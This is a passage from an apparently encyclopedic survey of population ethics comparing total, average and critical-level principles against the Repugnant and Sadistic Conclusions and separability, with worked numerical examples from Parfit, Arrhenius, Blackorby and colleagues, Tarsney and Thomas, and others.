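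Nebel shows that it is unstable to hold that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of minor ones, while a single excellent life is not. The argument assumes that we can rank every pair of populations and that the ranking does not depend on unaffected people. Suppose a million minor lives are at least as good as one excellent life. Then two million are at least as good as two excellent lives, since we can replace the excellent lives one at a time. If we repeat this step for all ten billion, we find that ten quadrillion minor lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones.

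Nebel avoids this result by saying that we cannot rank some pairs of populations. A large enough advantage in important goods outweighs any amount of trivial goods, while a smaller advantage outweighs only a limited amount. As an invented example, suppose each excellent life contains one unit of important goods and each minor life contains one unit of trivial goods. Suppose also that an advantage of more than five important units outweighs any number of trivial units, while with a smaller advantage each important unit outweighs only up to nine. One excellent life is then better than nine minor lives but cannot be ranked against ten or more, while six excellent lives are better than any number of minor lives.

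Parfit's view is similar. He calls two very different things "imprecisely equally good" when neither is better and they are not precisely equal. For example, being a doctor might be neither better nor worse than being a fairly successful writer, and this might still be true if the writer were slightly more successful, even though that would make the writing career better.

This gives him an answer to arguments like Huemer's. His own version compares three populations. In the first, everyone is at level 100. In the second, the same number of people are at 200 and a million times as many are at 1. The third is the same size as the second, but everyone is at 2. He accepts that the second is better than the first but denies that the third is better than the second. At level 2 there would be no art, science, deep love or friendship, and he thinks that losing all of these outweighs the larger total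 and greater equality.

The answer is much less convincing when the steps are small. In another of Parfit's examples, we start with some people at a welfare of 101 and a million times as many at 95, and move to a population where everyone has 99. The best-off lose only 2, while everyone else gains 4. If this is an improvement, we can repeat the argument at slightly lower levels until we reach Z. Parfit therefore says that the two populations are imprecisely equally good. He concedes that this is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible. Someone who suspects that the intuition against Z is a bias has little reason to agree with him.

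Huemer makes a related objection to an earlier version of Parfit's view, which held that losing the best things in life makes an outcome worse whatever else people gain. Haydn's music is only slightly less good than Mozart's, other music is only slightly less good than Haydn's, and so on down to the mediocre, so it is hard to see where a difference could arise that no amount of the lesser good would make up for. Nebel replies that the boundary may be vague. Some lives can be excellent and others not, even if there is no precise point at which a life stops being excellent.

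Nebel thinks the most serious problem arises from uncertainty. Suppose one charity will certainly give millions of people a trivial benefit, while another has a small chance of freeing some enslaved children. If any chance of an important good takes priority, we should choose the second charity, however tiny its chance of success. Nebel's theory implies only that we may always choose it, but even this may be too permissive when the chance is close to zero. His theory also depends on values being incommensurable, and he has come to seriously doubt that they can be.

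### The weaker conclusion for critical levels

A positive critical level blocks the Repugnant Conclusion without any claim about higher goods, because lives with welfare too close to zero no longer add to the score. But the same trade-off reappears just above the critical level, where for any excellent population, some larger population of lives barely above that level counts as better. If the critical level is 2, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 have a score of 980 billion, and slightly more than 9.8 trillion people at 2.1 have a higher score.

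How bad this is depends on how good a life at the critical level is. Lives at 2.1 are only a little better than barely worth living, so someone who rejects Z will probably reject this population too. Parfit thinks the conclusion would be significantly less repugnant if lives at the critical level were "reasonably good", in Broome's phrase.

Raising the critical level has two effects on comparisons with the base population, as the next table shows.

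| Critical level | People needed at 6 | People needed at 0.1 above the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 1,001 at 0.1 |
| 2 | 21 | 801 at 2.1 |
| 5 | 51 | 501 at 5.1 |
| 8 | No number | 201 at 8.1 |

As the critical level rises, more people at a given welfare are needed to outweigh the base population, and once the level reaches their welfare, no number is enough. The larger populations that can still outweigh it have better lives. With a critical level of 8, their average welfare must be above 8, so ranking them above the base population hardly seems repugnant.

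The number of people needed, shown in the last column, falls as the critical level rises because the base population's score falls. The drawback of a high critical level is that more lives worth living count as losses, including a life at 7 when the critical level is 8.

One possible way to avoid this drawback is to give lives between zero and the critical level no value either way. Parfit objects that it would then not matter whether the people in this range had reasonably good lives or lives barely worth living, an implication he calls the Callous Conclusion. Subtracting the critical level from everyone's welfare avoids this conclusion, because any gain to an existing person still raises the score.

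### One person at 10.1

The average principle ranks A above Z however many people Z contains, because extra people cannot make up for a lower average. This holds when A and Z include everyone who ever lives, although a similar conclusion can return if there are also many unaffected people. But ignoring numbers creates the opposite problem. If only one person ever lived, with a welfare of 10.1, the average principle would rank that world above one with ten people, or ten billion, at 10.

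The total and critical-level principles rank the single person at 10.1 above one person at 10 but below two people at 10. The single person has a total of 10.1 and a critical-level score of 8.1, compared with 20 and 16 for the two people. Blackorby and colleagues reject the average principle's "stark trade-offs" of this kind. They also reject a modified version of the principle that keeps these trade-offs for populations with positive average well-being.

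Few philosophers defend the average principle. Pressman (2015) does in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, though he acknowledges a near consensus that the view is absurd. He points out that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications, and argues that we should still endorse the average principle. If its rivals also have absurd implications, having one is not enough to rule it out. But this reply works only if preferring one person to ten billion people who are almost as happy is no worse than what the other principles imply. Many people would find it worse than accepting lives just above a fairly high critical level.

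Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, gives a more positive reason for averaging. A high average means that the population is generally doing well, whereas a very large total might only reflect a great many lives barely worth living. To Grill, the number of future people doesn't seem important if there are enough of them for rich and varied lives and if humanity continues over time. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, thought that a version of averaging captured the neutrality of creating happy people better than a range of incomparable population sizes did. But he found that version problematic and turned to the total principle instead.

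The condition that there are enough people for varied lives helps in realistic cases. A person living entirely alone would lack friendship and most of culture, so they would be unlikely to have a welfare of 10.1. But the average principle contains no such condition. If we stipulate that the lone person's life is that good, the principle still ranks that world first.

Grill's own proposal averages the lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and adds up these averages across all years. This gives value to humanity's survival. If only one person is ever born, with welfare of 10.1, the score is 10.1, while two years of births at an average of 10 score 20. But the number of people born within a year still makes no difference, so a world with one birth a year at 10.1 ranks above a world with a billion births a year at 10 if both last equally long. Grill concedes that his proposal does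 not remove the preference for small populations.

Adding up the yearly averages also brings back a form of the Repugnant Conclusion, as Thomas Hurka pointed out about such views in 1982. Five million years in which everyone has a welfare of 1,000 score the same as five billion years in which everyone has a welfare of 1, so a slightly longer period at 1 would be better. Grill is willing to accept this because he finds it more intuitive to value how long humanity lasts than how many people live. For those who find it repugnant, he suggests giving extra weight to years with high averages, so that a period of low welfare would have to last much longer to compensate.

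## Populations that contain lives not worth living

It is harder to weigh numbers against quality of life when some of the lives are bad for the people who live them. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* gives an example. The base population is ten people at welfare level 10, and we must add either 100 people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, or one person at level −1, whose life is slightly worse than neutral.

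| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base population alone | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Base population and 100 people at 1 | 200 | 1.82 | −20 |
| Base population and one person at −1 | 99 | 9 | 77 |

On the total principle, it is better to add the 100 people. On the average and critical-level principles, it is better to add the one person whose life is not worth living. Adding that person lowers the average from 10 to 9 and the critical-level value from 80 to 77, but adding the 100 people, whose lives are worth living, lowers both further.

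Arrhenius named this result the Sadistic Conclusion: when we add people without affecting anyone else, it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. He first raised it against the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's compromise between the total and average principles. Ng multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population increases. In Arrhenius's example, one person has a welfare of 100, and each further person adds nine-tenths as much to the multiplier as the person before. Adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a multiplier of 2.71, for a score of about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a multiplier of 1.9, for a score of about 94. The compromise therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion, as the average principle does.

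### How many good lives it takes

If the two added groups are the same size, all three principles rank adding people with positive welfare above adding people with negative welfare, because the resulting populations are also the same size. The Sadistic Conclusion therefore arises only when the two groups differ in size.

On the critical-level principle, adding m people at a positive level v below the critical level c lowers the score by m(c − v), and adding p people at −w lowers it by p(c + w). Adding the m people is therefore worse when m is greater than p(c + w)/(c − v). With a critical level of 2, adding one person at −1 lowers the score by 3 and each person at 1 lowers it by 1, so adding four people at 1 is worse than adding one person at −1. On the average principle, two people at 1 are enough, because adding them to the base population lowers the average to 8.5.

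The average principle also has this implication when the good lives are much better. Adding eleven people at 8 lowers the average to about 8.95, so the principle ranks adding the one person at −1 higher. It even ranks adding one person at −10 above adding 101 people at 8. The critical-level principle with a critical level of 2 never ranks these bad additions above the good ones, since every life at 8 raises the score. It ranks adding good lives below adding bad ones only if the good lives have welfare below the critical level.

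The critical-level version of the Sadistic Conclusion is easier to accept when the critical level is low. If the level is 8, a life at 7 lowers the population's value by 1 and a life at −10 lowers it by 18, so adding nineteen people at 7 is worse than adding one person at −10. Greaves describes a dilemma in which raising the critical level makes the weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept but the Sadistic Conclusion harder.

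### Comparing additions and comparing whole populations

Authors define the Sadistic Conclusion differently. Arrhenius and Greaves compare two additions to the same population, while Blackorby and colleagues, in their 2001 paper, compare whole populations. A principle implies their version if, for every population in which everyone has the same negative welfare, it ranks as worse some larger population in which everyone has positive welfare. This is very close to Arrhenius's Strong Sadistic Conclusion, that for every population containing only lives with negative welfare, some population containing only lives with positive welfare is worse.

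The average principle implies the Sadistic Conclusion about additions, but not the one about whole populations. If everyone in a population has positive welfare, the average is positive, so it is higher than the average of any population in which everyone has negative welfare.

The critical-level principle leads to both if the critical level is positive. Blackorby and colleagues show this with a critical level of 30. One person at −30 has a score of −60, while four people at 10 have a score of 4 × (10 − 30) = −80, so the principle ranks the four people with good lives as worse. With a critical level of 2, ten people at −10 score −120, and 121 people at 1 score −121. However many people suffer, and however badly, a large enough population with good lives just below the critical level will have a lower score.

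The total principle leads to neither version, because lives with positive welfare always raise the total and lives with negative welfare always lower it.

Authors define the Sadistic Conclusion differently, so whether a principle avoids it can depend on the version used. Blackorby and colleagues constructed a modified critical-level principle that avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and their version of the Sadistic Conclusion. It sorts populations into three bands, from best to worst. The top band contains populations whose average wellbeing is above the critical level, ranked by their critical-level scores. The middle band contains those with a positive average no higher than the critical level, ranked by their averages. The bottom band contains those with an average of zero or below, ranked by their totals. The bottom band therefore includes every population of only bad lives and no population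 of only good lives.

But in the first example, with a critical level of 2, adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to 1.82, which is in the middle band, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, which is in the top band. The modified principle therefore still favors adding the bad life, so it implies Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion even though it avoids the 2001 version.

### When misery raises the average

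In the cases above, adding a person with a bad life makes the population worse, and, surprisingly, adding good lives makes it worse still. Under the average principle, adding a bad life can also be an improvement. In the earlier example of two people at 6 and −14, adding a third person at −2 raises the average from −4 to −3.33, although the total falls from −8 to −10 and the critical-level score, with a critical level of 2, falls from −12 to −16.

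In Parfit's case Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing. The exceptions are the sadistic tyrants who make them suffer. The victims would kill themselves, but the tyrants have made this impossible. The tyrants truthfully tell the victims that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. If a thousand victims at −100 have a thousand children at −99, then, excluding the tyrants, the average rises from −100 to −99.5, although the total falls from −100,000 to −199,000. Parfit concludes that, on the average principle, the victims ought to have these children, and he calls this absurd.

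Such verdicts violate Arrhenius's Negative Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding people with negative welfare, without affecting anyone else, makes a population worse. He regards this as uncontroversial. Because the average principle violates it, Hell Three is a more serious problem than the Sadistic Conclusion. A defender of the Sadistic Conclusion can say that we are choosing the lesser of two evils, but in Hell Three the alternative is simply not to have the children, and having them benefits nobody.

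A miserable starting population also reverses the numbers in the first example. Suppose that ten people are at −10, and we must add either one person at 1 or 100 people at −1. The average rises to −9 if we add the one good life and to −1.82 if we add the 100 bad ones, so the average principle favors adding the bad lives. The total principle favors adding the good life, with totals of −99 and −200, and so does the critical-level principle with a critical level of 2, with scores of −121 and −420.

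One way to repair the average principle is to rank populations with positive averages by their average, rank all others by their total, and place every population in the first group above every population in the second. Blackorby and colleagues call this restricted average utilitarianism. Under this rule, adding the children in Hell Three makes things worse because it lowers the total. But the averages in the first example are all positive, so the rule still ranks adding one person at −1 above adding 100 people at 1.

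### What the total principle accepts

Under the total principle, adding a bad life is never better than adding a good one, but enough good lives can make up for any amount of misery. The next table compares the base population with one that combines ten very bad lives with 201 lives barely worth living. The last two rows compare the same ten bad lives with a larger number of lives only slightly below zero.

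| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Ten people at −10 and 201 people at 1 | 101 | 0.48 | −321 |
| Ten people at −10 | −100 | −10 | −120 |
| 101 people at −1 | −101 | −1 | −303 |

The total principle ranks the mixed population in the second row above the base population. If the ten people at −10 were at −1,000 instead, the mixed population would need 10,101 people at 1 to outrank the base population. However low the welfare of those ten, some number of people at 1 is always enough. The ranking would be the same if the ten people who suffer were the ten who would otherwise have lived at 10, because the total does not depend on who has which level of welfare.

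The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of excellent lives, there is a better population that combines terrible lives with enough lives barely worth living. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) reports that many people consider this conclusion even more important to avoid than the Repugnant Conclusion, because it also involves creating very bad lives.

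People find the Very Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept because it implies that very small benefits to many people can compensate for extreme suffering. Most would still agree that good lives can sometimes make up for bad ones. Arrhenius considers the maximin principle, which ranks populations by the welfare of their worst-off member. On that principle, a million people at 100 and one person at −1 are worse than a million and one people at 1. Most people would disagree, because they would accept a slightly bad life for one person to avoid an enormous loss for everyone else.

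The average and critical-level principles both rank the base population above the mixed population in the table. But the critical-level principle allows the same kind of trade when the 201 lives are slightly better. If those people are at 3 instead of 1, they add 201 to the score and the ten people at −10 subtract 120. The total is 81, higher than the base population's 80. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues more generally that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

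The average principle doesn't allow this trade between whole populations, because no number of people at 1 or 3 can bring the average up to 10. Budolfson and Spears prove that it allows a version of the trade when there are many other people whom the choice doesn't affect.

### A larger population of milder misery

The last two rows of the table show a negative version of the Repugnant Conclusion. The total principle ranks 101 people at −1 below ten people at −10. More generally, for any population of people in agony, it ranks some larger population of people whose lives are barely not worth living as worse.

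The critical-level principle has the same implication with fewer people. Forty-one people at −1 score −123, which is below the −120 of the ten people at −10. The larger population does not even need to contain bad lives. The principle ranks 121 people at 1 below the ten people at −10, which is the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. On the total principle, a population of people at or above zero can never be worse than one whose members are in agony.

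The average principle ranks any number of people at −1 above ten people at −10. Some readers will agree with that ranking, but the principle ignores numbers even when the difference in suffering per person is tiny. Two of Parfit's other cases show this. In Hell One, the last generation of humanity consists of ten innocent people who each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, it consists of ten million innocent people who suffer just as intensely for fifty years minus a day. Parfit says Hell Two would clearly not be better, since it contains almost a million times as much suffering. He was criticizing the idea that we should choose moral principles by asking what would be best for us if we were certain to exist. But if we consider only the last generation, the average principle also ranks Hell Two as better, because each person suffers slightly less.

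It is hard to agree with Parfit about these cases while denying that enough mild misery can outweigh agony. If ten million people suffering for fifty years less a day is worse than ten people suffering for the full fifty years, then perhaps a much larger number suffering for fifty years less two days is worse still. Repeating this step leads to people whose lives are only just not worth living. Anyone who wants to stop earlier must say where numbers stop mattering, as defenders of higher goods must when they resist the Repugnant Conclusion.

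People also disagree about whether we need to resist the reversed conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues leave it out of their list of tests because they find it difficult to see why it is repugnant. One reason to agree is that everyone in the larger population has a bad life, so it is not surprising that a great many such lives would be very bad taken together. But Nebel's comparison with billions of people tortured throughout their lives gives us reason to hesitate. If we could prevent either the torture or some number of slightly bad lives, many people would think we should prevent the torture, however large that number was.

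### Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's defense

Blackorby and colleagues accept their whole-population version of the Sadistic Conclusion for two reasons. The first is that it follows step by step from a judgment that supporters of a positive critical level already make. With a critical level of 2, ten people at −10 score −120, while ten people at 1 score −10, which is much better. Each further person added at 1 lowers the score by 1, so a population of 120 people at 1 is exactly as bad as the ten people at −10, and a population of 121 is worse. Anyone who thinks that each of these additions makes things worse should expect enough of them to be very bad.

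This shows that the conclusion is consistent with the rest of the critical-level principle, but doesn't make it more plausible. We can run the same argument in reverse. If 121 people with lives worth living are clearly not worse than ten people in misery, then something is wrong with the claim that each added person at 1 makes the population worse by the same amount. Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion has a similar structure, and people who reject that conclusion also reject one of the argument's steps.

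Blackorby and colleagues' other reason is that we would rarely have to act on the Sadistic Conclusion. If any available option has average welfare above the critical level, the best option on the critical-level principle will too. The principle would then never tell us to choose a population of only miserable people, whose average welfare is negative. They infer that we need not worry about the conclusion if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is above the critical level.

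This answers their own version well, but it does not work for Arrhenius's. In the first example, the option with one person at −1 has an average of 9, well above the critical level of 2. Under the critical-level principle, we should choose that option if the only alternative is to add 100 people at 1. A high average across all of history makes such cases more likely, because adding miserable people can then leave the average above the critical level. In practice, we might usually be able to add nobody, which the principle ranks higher than either addition, but that depends on which options we have.

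According to Arrhenius, the philosopher Erik Carlson also doubts that the Sadistic Conclusion is unacceptable. Blackorby and colleagues also have a more general reason for tolerating it. They would rather accept it than let people who are unaffected by a choice change the ranking of the options.

### Whether the name is unfair

Some of the resistance may come from the word "sadistic". Parfit thought the name unfair, because people who accept the conclusion would regret the existence of those who suffer. This fits the critical-level principle, under which a person's suffering never counts as good. Raising someone from −1 to 0 improves the score by 1, just as raising someone from 10 to 11 does. Tännsjö, who defends the Repugnant Conclusion, similarly complains that names such as "very repugnant" and "sadistic" are slurs.

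A fairer name would not remove the objection, because the claim would still be that one person with a bad life can be a less serious loss than a hundred people with lives worth living. Parfit criticized the name but added that he "cannot see how this view could be true". He gave no further argument there, but he went on to defend the view that anyone whose life is worth living makes the world in one way better by existing. Anyone who accepts that view has no reason to count the people at 1 as a loss.

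*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* (Subramanian 2023) also argues that the wording makes the conclusion sound worse than it is. "Positive welfare" suggests that the people we decline to add would have had good lives, when they might have had very deprived ones. Subramanian finds Arrhenius's 2006 formulation less disturbing than the original. On that formulation, for any number of lives with any negative welfare, there are situations in which adding them would be better than adding some number of lives with positive welfare. But this is a stronger claim, since the original required only that adding some bad lives could be better than adding some good ones. The critical-level principle implies the stronger claim too. With a critical level of 2, adding a million people at −100 is better than adding slightly more than 102 million people at 1.

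### Whether the conclusion has much content

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that the Sadistic Conclusion adds almost nothing to a more familiar dispute, which is whether it would be bad to create a large, permanent underclass whose lives are only just worth living. If it would be, then other outcomes will be bad but less so, and one of them might be the creation of a single person whose life is slightly below zero. On this argument, the single victim is only an example of a smaller loss.

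Subramanian builds on this argument. He sees the Sadistic Conclusion as ranking one bad thing above another, rather than above a good one. He also thinks the comparison should depend on how badly off the victims are, how deprived the others are and how many people are in each group. When a few people are only slightly below zero and a great many are only slightly above it, he does not find it shocking to prefer adding the few.

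In an example from Arrhenius, the critical-level principle produces a similar oddity without any bad lives, which supports Armstrong's diagnosis. Ten childless people are each at 0.5. If they had ten children, the parents would benefit and all twenty people would be at 1, which would raise both the total and the average. But with a critical level of 2, the score would fall from −15 to −20, so the outcome would be worse according to the principle. This happens because each life at 1 counts as a loss, and such losses add up without limit.

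Armstrong's choice of example is less convincing. A commenter on *Embracing the sadistic conclusion*, a version of his argument on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that belonging to an underclass harms people in ways that having few resources does not. The word "underclass" also suggests injustice and humiliation, which we may object to for reasons other than low welfare. A cleaner test would put the 100 people at 1 out of contact with everyone else, like the people in the Americas in Parfit's example. It would then be harder to see why their existence is a loss at all.

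Someone who thinks that adding barely good lives is a loss need not accept the whole Sadistic Conclusion. They can hold that it never makes a population as much worse as adding someone in terrible pain, because only the person in pain has reason to regret having been born. This position is awkward close to zero, where lives at 0.01 and −0.01 hardly differ, but much more attractive when the bad life is at −100. The critical-level principle rules it out even then. With a critical level of 2, adding 103 people at 1 is worse than adding one person at −100. The Sadistic Conclusion therefore implies more than Armstrong allows, namely that adding enough barely good lives is worse than adding one life with any degree of suffering.

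The argument also does little to defend the average principle. That principle can rank adding people with lives at 8 below adding a miserable person, but few people would agree that adding people at 8 is bad. The idea of a lesser evil also does not apply to Hell Three, where the average principle counts adding miserable people as an improvement.

Subramanian proposes a compromise for people who dislike both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. He distinguishes a lower level of welfare, above which a life is better than barely worth living, from a higher one, above which a life is decent. He assumes that people are uncomfortable accepting lives below the higher level and rejecting lives above the lower one. Each discomfort grows with the square of the distance between the critical level and the relevant welfare level, and he chooses the critical level that minimizes their weighted sum.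 If the two welfare levels are 2 and 6 and the weights are equal, the critical level is 4.

This is a reasonable way to choose a critical level, but it doesn't avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 4, adding a person at −1 lowers the population's value by 5 and adding a person at 3 lowers it by 1, so adding six people at 3 is worse than adding one person at −1. Any positive critical level gives some result of this kind.

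## Whether people the choice does not affect should count

Blackorby and colleagues add the ancient mathematician Euclid to Parfit's example about one family to show why people unaffected by a choice should not change the ranking of the options.

### A family and Euclid

Suppose a single parent has a child with a disability whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. In option x, the parent spends the resources on this child, who then has a welfare of 5. In option y, the parent has a second child and spends the resources on that child, who has a welfare of 6, while the first stays at 0. The choice does not affect the welfare of the parent, which is 6 either way, or of Euclid, who died long ago.

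The family's total is 11 in x and 12 in y, so the total principle ranks y higher, which conflicts with many people's moral intuition. With a critical level of 2, x scores 7 and y scores 6, so the critical-level principle ranks x higher, as it would with any critical level above 1. Including Euclid changes neither ranking, because he adds the same amount to both options' scores.

On the average principle, the ranking depends on how well Euclid lived.

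| Euclid's welfare | Average in x | Average in y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid left out | 5.5 | 4 | x |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | x |
| 0 | 3.67 | 3 | x |
| −8 | 1 | 1 | Equally good |
| −10 | 0.33 | 0.5 | y |

Under the average principle, option x is better if Euclid's welfare was above −8, and y is better if it was below. A very bad life for Euclid lowers the average less in y, which has one more person. Blackorby and colleagues give the averages without Euclid as 3.7 and 3, but those are the averages with Euclid at 0. They also write that the average principle favors x if Euclid's life was good and y if it was not, but x still has the higher average if his life was moderately bad. With Euclid at −5, the average is 2 in x and 1.75 in y.

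### What separability requires

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a ranking separable if adding the same group of people, at the same welfare levels, to two populations never changes which one is better. With a separable ranking, we can compare two options while ignoring everyone who has the same welfare in both. The total and critical-level principles satisfy this requirement, which economists call existence independence, but the average principle does not.

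Blackorby and colleagues also describe two weaker requirements. The weakest applies only when the populations compared are the same size. Even the average principle meets it, because both totals are divided by the same number. Under the stronger one, the welfare of unaffected people must not matter, but their number may. Suppose the critical level is 0 for adding someone to a population of up to three people and 9 for adding someone to a larger one. With Euclid included, y scores 1 more than x, however well or badly he lived. But if we discover that Euclid had a twin brother with the same welfare, the second child becomes the fifth person instead of the fourth. The critical level for adding that child is then 9, so x scores 8 more than y.

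### Arguments for leaving unaffected people out

Blackorby and colleagues support full separability with a story about a space colony. A small group leaves Earth, drifts for several generations and settles on a planet of a distant star. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and nothing either group does will ever affect the other. When the colonists make an important decision, it seems they should be able to consider only themselves. On the average principle, they would also need to know how many people lived on Earth and how well they lived.

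The best-known argument of this kind, which Jeff McMahan raised against the average principle in 1981, concerns the distant past. Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984, with the ancient Egyptians as the unaffected people. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 8, and the average for everyone else who ever lives is 7.9. On the average principle, having the child makes the world better. But if archaeologists discover that the Egyptians lived better than anyone had thought, and the average is really 8.1, having the child makes the world worse. Most people find it absurd that Egyptology could bear on whether having the child makes the world better.

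There is also a practical argument for separability, since we know very little about how well the dead lived or about distant future people whom our decisions will not affect. Blackorby and colleagues suspect that decision makers will have to act as if they accepted separability, because they lack the information to do anything else. This is a good reason to use a separable principle in practice, but it doesn't show that the missing facts are irrelevant. Someone who thinks those facts matter could use estimates.

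### Reasons to let them count

People who care about equality have a reason to resist separability. Whether a new person makes a society more or less equal depends on how well off the others are, even if their own welfare stays the same. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) describes a view that objects to inequality only between people who stand in certain relationships, such as belonging to the same political community. On this view, it might be wrong to create someone with a slightly positive life who would be much worse off than everyone around them. The view violates separability, but it is not absurd in the way the Egyptian example is. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears therefore don't think that anyone troubled by the Egyptian example must accept separability in full.

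This is a good defense of letting some unaffected people count, but it gives little support to the average principle, which ignores inequality and gives ancient Egyptians the same weight as next-door neighbors. Separable principles can also address some of the concern for equality by giving priority to the worse off, as long as that priority depends on each person's own welfare and not on how they compare with others.

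Another reason to resist is that we may have to give up separability to get something we want more. Blackorby and colleagues' three-band principle avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and their version of the Sadistic Conclusion, but its ranking of the family's options depends on how well off Euclid is. With a critical level of 2 and Euclid at 10, both averages are above the critical level, and x ranks higher, by 15 to 14. With Euclid at −14, both averages are negative, so the principle ranks the options by their totals, and y, at −2, ranks above x, at −3. Someone who finds the Sadistic Conclusion intolerable might accept this dependence, though Blackorby and colleagues do not.

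### Which principles are separable

Separability rules out much more than the average principle. Blackorby and colleagues report a theorem that only critical-level principles, possibly with transformed welfare levels, satisfy it together with some basic axioms. They assume that a principle ranks every pair of populations consistently, and they add four further requirements:

- **Strong Pareto:** if the same people exist in two outcomes, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first is better.
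- **Continuity:** when the population is fixed, small changes in welfare do not produce sudden jumps in the ranking.
- **Anonymity:** it does not matter which person has which welfare level.
- **Existence of critical levels:** for every population, there is some welfare level at which adding a person makes it neither better nor worse.

Part of the proof starts by supposing that adding a person at level c to the base population of ten people at 10 leaves it exactly as good. The addition does not affect the original ten, so separability lets us replace them with any other group without changing the comparison. Adding a person at c must therefore be neutral for every population, so there is only one critical level. The average principle violates separability because its critical level changes with the average.

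The rest of the proof concerns how to combine welfare levels. If unaffected people never matter in comparisons between populations of the same size, the ranking must come from converting each person's welfare to a number and adding up the numbers. Full separability also requires the conversion to be the same for populations of every size. A population's score is then the sum of g(u) − g(c) over its members, where u is a person's welfare, c is the critical level and g is the conversion. If g leaves welfare unchanged, this is the ordinary critical-level principle. Otherwise it is a "generalized" version.

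The theorem doesn't fix the critical level. It could be zero, so the total principle is still a candidate. People who accept separability but reject one of the other axioms aren't committed to this family. A principle with a critical range can be separable but has no single neutral level. Tarsney and Thomas describe another separable principle, critical-level leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off and so violates continuity.

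### A route through risk

Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, reach the same family of principles by considering lotteries. They keep most of the basic axioms and assume that we rank lotteries by the expected value of their outcomes. One of their theorems adds the premise that it is better to give the higher chance of existing to whichever of two possible people would be better off.

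The average principle violates this premise in the following case. If a coin lands heads, there will be ten people at 10, and if it lands tails, ten different people at 0. We can add either a person at 2 if it lands heads or another person at 1 if it lands tails. The premise implies that adding the person at 2 is better. So does the total principle, with expected totals of 51 and 50.5, and so does the critical-level principle with a critical level of 2. The average principle implies that adding the person at 1 is better, with an expected average of about 5.05 against 4.64. This is because adding that person would raise a low average, while adding the person at 2 would lower a high one.

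The premise is plausible and does not mention unaffected people. But accepting it means choosing between the two possible people without considering who else would be alive, so anyone who resists separability will probably resist the premise too.

Another of their theorems adds two premises. The first is that we can ignore people who are certain to exist at a known level of welfare. The second is that we should be neutral about risks to population size when everyone would be equally well off, so that ten billion people at some level are as good as an even chance of five billion or fifteen billion at that level. Without the second premise, ignoring unaffected people would also allow rules that multiply together a figure for each person instead of adding the figures. The average principle satisfies the second premise, so it conflicts with this theorem only over the first.

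Spears and Zuber say that one could use their results to argue against the critical-level family. Suppose two people each have an even chance of a welfare of 1 or 0. In one lottery they both get the same result, while in the other exactly one gets 1. Critical-level principles rank the lotteries as equally good, because each person has the same prospects in both. Many egalitarians prefer the first lottery, because it never leaves one person better off than the other. This preference is reasonable, and it conflicts with separability even though the number of people is fixed.

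### When many people are unaffected

The average principle is not separable, but Tarsney and Thomas prove that it behaves like a separable principle when enough people are unaffected. Its rankings then match those of a critical-level principle whose critical level is the average welfare of the unaffected people.

To see why, suppose that the unaffected people have an average welfare of c, and we add a group to them. The average changes by the group's critical-level score, with c as the critical level, divided by the size of the enlarged population. If there are enough unaffected people, that size is almost the same whichever group we add, so the average principle ranks the groups by their critical-level scores.

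The family example shows this with small numbers. If nine unaffected people are at 0, the average is 1 in both options. If there are ten or more, the average principle ranks y higher, as the total principle does. But if the unaffected people are at 2, the average principle ranks x higher however many of them there are, as the critical-level principle does with a critical level of 2.

The same thing happens with the populations that illustrated the Repugnant Conclusion, 101 people at 1 and ten people at 10. If no one else exists, the average principle ranks the ten well above the 101. If there are also z unaffected people at 0, the averages are 101/(101 + z) and 100/(10 + z). These are equal when z is 9,090, and when z is larger the average principle ranks the 101 higher. z has to be this large only because the totals, 101 and 100, are so close. If we replace the 101 people with 200 people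 at 1, any z above 180 is enough.

The real numbers are much larger. About a hundred billion humans have ever lived, and if animals count, humans are a tiny minority. Tarsney and Thomas assume that a hundred billion mammals have been alive at any time in the last 66 million years, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. This gives about 660 quadrillion past mammals, which they consider a very conservative estimate. Most of these animals had short lives, so their average lifetime welfare may be close to zero. If so, the average principle would rank most of our options in almost the same way as the total principle does.

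If the average welfare of unaffected beings is below zero, the average principle can rank adding people whose lives are not worth living above adding people with excellent lives. With 300 unaffected people at −2, adding 200 people at −1 gives an average of −1.6, while adding ten people at 10 gives a slightly lower average of about −1.61.

A defender of the average principle could reply that we should consider only people our actions could physically affect, which would exclude the dead and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also bring people who hold the same view into conflict. Suppose Alice acts first and Bob acts later, and each considers only people who are alive after they act. Alice can create one person at 0, who will die before Bob acts, or one person at −1, who will live in Bob's time. Bob will then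 create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

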